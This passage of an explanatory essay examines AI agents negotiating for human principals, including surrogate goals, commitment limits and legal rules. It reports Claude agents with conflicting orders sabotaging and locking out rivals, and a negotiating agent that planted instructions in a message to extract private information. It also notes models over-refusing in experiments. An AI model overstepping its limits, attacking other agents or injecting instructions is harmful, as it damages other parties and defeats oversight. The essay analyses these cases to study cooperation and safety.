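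In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents fought and then often made peace. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that the motive for the experiment was that agents work well when they can treat one another as tools, but stumble when they meet as equals with their own goals. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reports that three Claude agents had four hours to convert the same software into another programming language. Each was told to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

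Only one version could end up in use. The agents' work kept disappearing, and they concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. Some asked a human for help. Others sabotaged their rivals more and more aggressively, disrupting their programs and shutting them out of the system.

Many of these fights ended in a truce. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and agents running on its Mythos 5 model reached a truce in 98% of runs, according to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. They removed the harmful programs they had written, left written apologies, and asked a person to resolve the conflict. In other runs, one agent forced the others out, the rivals gave up, or nothing was settled. Some truces came after an agent had locked its rivals out and then reconsidered.

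The agents could reach those late truces because they could still undo what they had done. If the first agent to lock out its rivals had also given up the power to let them back in, it could not have ended the lockout when it later changed course.

The experiment differs from a negotiation between Ana's and Ben's delegates in other ways. The agents had conflicting orders but no rival principals, so they could hand the problem to a person with authority over all of them. Ana and Ben have no shared boss, and a delegate that apologised and stopped work might be letting its principal down. The agents also had nothing to divide, and they started fighting because they mistook an accident for an attack. A message at the start might have prevented much of the trouble, but Ana's delegate could explain its lawsuit clearly and still cause harm. All three agents ran on the same model, so they may not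 be as ready to forgive agents that run on other models.

### Do gains in coercion cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that gains in coercive skill cancel out while gains in cooperative skill add up. In the lawsuit example, if Ana and Ben have equally good delegates and each extracts $40,000 from the other, the payments do cancel. But if each delegate has orders never to pay, both lawsuits go ahead. Each partner then loses $60,000 from being sued and $10,000 from suing, a total of $70,000 each.

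Deterrence, the proposed answer to destructive threats, helps here. Suppose Ana knows that Ben's delegate will answer any lawsuit with one of its own, costing her $60,000 and him $10,000. She would then lose $70,000 if he refused, so her threat is worth making only if the chance that he will pay is at least 64%, up from 20%. Fewer people would risk such a threat. But each failed threat would cost the pair $140,000, twice as much as before, so deterrence would reduce the total damage only if it more than halved the number of threats carried out.

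Nuclear deterrence has also depended on leaders who could decide at the last moment not to attack. Ana's locked delegate can't make that decision. Payne's models could have, but they never conceded anything.

The claim that cooperative skills add up is more convincing. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments that one side makes alone. If both partners had given up the right to sue in the sale agreement, Ana could not have credibly threatened Ben with a lawsuit. Both would have had good reason to sign such a clause while neither knew whose threats would succeed. Ana has much less reason to sign once she has a delegate that can frighten Ben into paying.

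## Ways to make delegates less likely to cause conflict

Ana is unlikely to agree to give up a profitable threat, so a remedy has to appeal to self-interested people as well as reduce harm. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann proposed a remedy that doesn't require Ana to give anything up.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann proposes giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal, in the hope that anyone making a threat will target that goal instead of something the agent's principal values. In the lawsuit example, Ana demands $40,000 from Ben and threatens a suit that would cost him $60,000 and her $10,000. Ben could tell his delegate to treat a threat by Ana to burn $10,000 of her own money exactly as it would treat the threat to sue. If Ana then threatens to burn the money, the delegate refuses to pay, and she carries out the threat, she loses $10,000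 and Ben loses nothing.

Ana is no worse off, because her chance of being paid and what a refusal costs her stay the same. Someone who automated this threat against 100 people, 30 of whom paid, would still make $500,000. But surrogate goals would cut the targets' losses from $5.4 million to $1.2 million, since the 70 who refused would lose nothing.

An order never to pay would serve Ben better than a surrogate goal if Ana learned of it in time, but it could cost him $60,000 if she didn't. A surrogate goal is safer because if Ana never hears of it, she threatens to sue and Ben ends up in the same position as he would have without it.

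Ana must also believe that the goal is real. Ben's delegate has an obvious reason to ignore a fire that costs Ben nothing, and if Ana suspects it will, she will threaten to sue instead. Ben therefore has to prove what his delegate will do, which is the same problem people face when they try to prove that a delegate can't back down.

Even if Ana believes him, she has no reason to prefer the new threat, since both work equally well. Ben could give her one by making his delegate slightly less willing to give in to threats of lawsuits. But this may change how the delegate handles an ordinary threat from someone who has ignored the surrogate goal, as Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Spite is another obstacle. If Ana would give up 10 cents to cost Ben a dollar, his $60,000 loss is worth $6,000 to her, so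 suing costs her a net $4,000, while burning money costs her the full $10,000.

Ben may not know what it would cost Ana to carry out a threat, either. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the case in which only the threatener knows how much each threat would damage their reputation if carried out. Suppose the damage to Ana's reputation from suing would cost her another $5,000. Threatening to sue would then be worthwhile only if she had more than a 27% chance of being paid, but threatening to burn money would need only 20%. If her chance were 25%, the surrogate goal would give her a profitable threat where she had none before. Ben's delegate could ignore any threat to burn less than $15,000, but someone with no reputation to lose would then find it cheaper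 to sue.

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes delegates' instructions in a way that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the delegates would otherwise have played, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

In the divide-100 game, for example, delegates made hard demands more often when a second buyer guaranteed each side 10 after an impasse, and each side's average fell from 42 to 40. Suppose instead that both delegates bargain as if an impasse still left each side with nothing, and their principals collect the 10 afterwards. Talks still fail 16% of the time, and each side averages 43.6. But each principal is tempted to cheat. If Ana secretly tells her delegate about the second buyer, it earns 46 on average from a hard demand and only 42 from a soft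 one. Each principal would therefore need some way to check the other's instructions.

### The first test on language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wanted AI models to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as they gave in to ordinary threats that cost the threatener the same amount.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading them would cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse, and they sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate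 how often it gave in.

They compared four methods:

1. **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning** trained GPT-3.5 further on example answers, so that it would treat both kinds of threat alike.
3. **A three-step procedure** first asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, a second request had the model rewrite it as the matching ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the rewritten version.
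4. **The same procedure with a fine-tuned translator** used a specially trained model for the rewriting.

In the three-step procedure, each request starts with no record of the earlier ones, so the model making the decision has no information that the actual threat was harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, it will respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

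A delegate with a surrogate goal might also start protecting banknotes when nobody is threatening anyone, perhaps by campaigning against an art installation that burns them. The researchers tested for this in 1,216 other situations where the model could stop money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the model's chance of stepping in by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when it didn't.

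Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus's scores much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions. The researchers favoured the three-step procedure overall because it had the fewest side effects.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the fine-tuning was two years old by the time the results came out. Current models may refuse less often and translate better. The experiment also had no threatener, so it didn't test whether someone in Ana's position would believe that a delegate had a surrogate goal, or would switch to threatening that goal. Real delegates also have more than two possible responses. If Ana sued, Ben's delegate could countersue or offer to settle halfway through, and it isn't clear what the equivalent responses would be if she burned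 a pile of cash instead.

The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before they could test anything. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pizzas, as readily as to real ones. A delegate that gives in to pointless threats has a more basic problem than lacking a surrogate goal.

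### Limits on commitment, and human approval

A simpler remedy is to restrict what delegates can commit to. When Ana and Ben could each lock a delegate into demanding $99,000, and the locks held 90% of the time, 81% of sales failed and each partner averaged $9,500. If a negotiation platform made locks so easy to override that they held only 10% of the time, 1% of sales would fail and each partner would average $49,500.

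But neither partner would give up a reliable lock alone. If Ana did so and Ben didn't, her average would fall to $5,900. Someone else has to impose the limit, and where the delegates meet determines whether anyone can. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, or the agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A marketplace with shared rules could ban threats that a delegate cannot withdraw. On the open internet nobody could enforce the ban, and even if AI developers trained their models to refuse to make such threats, a principal could automate them with ordinary code.

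A milder rule would require a delegate to get a person's approval before carrying out a threat or giving a final refusal. In the café negotiation, both delegates would have had to ask their principals on Friday before letting the buyer leave, and Ana, worried about rent, might have settled for half. Many principals would want this protection for themselves. But Ana would have a reason to switch off approval for threats, because her delegate's threats are less believable if she can call them off.

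Human approval can weaken useful promises too. Suppose Ben could sell his half of the business elsewhere for $40,000, and Ana's delegate promises him $50,000 once their buyer has paid. If Ben sees a one-in-four chance that Ana will refuse to approve the payment, the promise is worth only $37,500 to him, and he sells elsewhere. Ana can avoid this by approving the promise when her delegate makes it and giving up her right to block the payment later.

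Approval also takes time, and people may come to grant it automatically, much as the missile operators in Iraq trusted their system. Anthropic warns that current institutions are built on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. This is a serious problem for a company with thousands of negotiations under way, but less so for two people selling a café.

### Agreements that bind both sides

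Some divorcing couples already use an agreement that makes it costly for either side to abandon talks. In *collaborative law*, both spouses and their lawyers agree that the lawyers will withdraw if the case goes to court. If that happens, both spouses must pay for new lawyers. Ana and Ben could agree that if their delegates fail, they will both pay for a mediator before doing anything else.

They could also replace some of the haggling with a fixed procedure. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) considers auctions as a way for AI agents to divide resources fairly. If both partners wanted the coffee machines, each delegate could submit one sealed bid, and the partner with the higher bid would take the machines and pay the other partner half that bid. The delegates couldn't stall or make threats during the auction, although they could still fight over whether to hold one.

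As with a clause against lawsuits, the best time for Ana and Ben to agree on such terms was when they opened the café, before either knew who would have the stronger position.

### Training delegates to cooperate

Developers could train delegates to consider the other side's interests even when their principals don't ask them to. This might make a principal's own results only slightly worse. In Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and half to help ensure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article. Some of the considerate agents took books that their principals had ranked lower so that nobody would be left without a book, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026).

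A colleague who misses out on a favourite novel loses less than Ana would by giving up $20,000. In the divide-100 game, a delegate known to make only soft demands would face a hard demand every time and get 30, compared with the usual average of 42. A selfish principal would want a delegate that cooperates with other cooperative delegates and stands firm against the rest. The delegate would have to tell the two kinds apart, and even two cooperative delegates can fail to agree if they have different ideas of what is fair.

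Models from the same developer can also differ greatly. *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders in an experiment, Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, while Sonnet and Opus settled the conflict by force. So a model can be disposed to make peace, but someone who wanted a fight could choose a different one.

### Reputation, and the example of lawyers

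Clients have long faced a similar choice when they hire lawyers. In *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that lawyers can inflame disputes but can also help clients cooperate. Each side may do better by fighting hard whatever the other does, and a lawyer paid by the hour earns more from a long fight. But lawyers meet one another repeatedly, while many clients have only one case. By hiring a lawyer known for cooperating, a client can credibly promise to cooperate, because the lawyer would risk a valuable reputation by breaking that promise. If the other side hires an aggressive lawyer, the client can switch to one too.

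This works only if the other side can learn the lawyer's reputation and the lawyer values it more than pleasing any one client. Gilson and Mnookin thought that divorce lawyers in a close-knit local community could meet these conditions more easily than large commercial firms.

An AI model could build a reputation much faster than a lawyer, since it may negotiate for millions of people. Its developer also has far more to lose than one customer's business. If the model matters more than the instructions, as in Project Swap, Ben could learn a lot just from knowing which model Ana uses. But instructions made a large difference to the simulated driving agents, and Ben can't see the instructions Ana gave her agent. A reputation for cooperating would be worth more if the developer refused some instructions from its own customers, as a lawyer might withdraw from a case. A model known for never conceding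 would also have a valuable reputation, and some principals would pay to use it.

In October 2026, the Financial Times cited people familiar with Anthropic's thinking who said the company had been asking law firms how they balance serving a client with reaching a reasonable outcome. According to Colliander's summary of the report, Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation, and how to make it suspicious of other agents without making it paranoid. Some suspicion is justified, because an agent in one of the MIT negotiations tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information by putting instructions in a message. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is also studying norms for negotiations between models, and that it declined to comment on the Financial Times report.

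Anthropic has explored the idea of a document, signed by the user, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Showing it to Ben's side might reassure him that Ana's delegate will not threaten him. But a document that forbade any deal below $70,000 could make Ana's hard demand more believable.

AI may be making it harder for human lawyers to settle cases. Lawyers told Law360, in *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, that clients who consult AI often develop unrealistic expectations and second-guess their lawyers' advice. This problem comes from AI advice rather than AI delegates, but a client who trusts a chatbot's unrealistic estimate of a claim may give a delegate equally unrealistic instructions.

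### Rules for negotiating agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. It sets no rules for how the agents should bargain.

Some general laws do restrain Ana. Courts can penalise people who bring groundless lawsuits, and demanding money with threats can be extortion. But if her delegate came up with the threat on its own, it may be hard to prove that she intended it. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a trade-press article about Project Deal, raises the question of whether liability should fall on the organisation deploying an agent, the AI provider or the person who wrote the instructions. Anthropic has warned investors that harm done by agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press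 Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The risk of such claims gives developers a financial reason to limit what delegates can do.

Human negotiators often have specific duties. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must let the client decide whether to settle and may not lie about important facts, though bluffing about the lowest acceptable offer is generally allowed. AI delegates have no such professional code. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest agents may need something like stockbrokers' licensing exams, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Such a test would help Ana avoid a delegate that misunderstands her, but it would help Ben only if it also covered how the delegate treats the other side.

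The framework by Reid and colleagues addresses dealings between agents more directly, but it is guidance for organisations and has no legal force. It assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. It does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, so it would offer little help to a divorcing couple.
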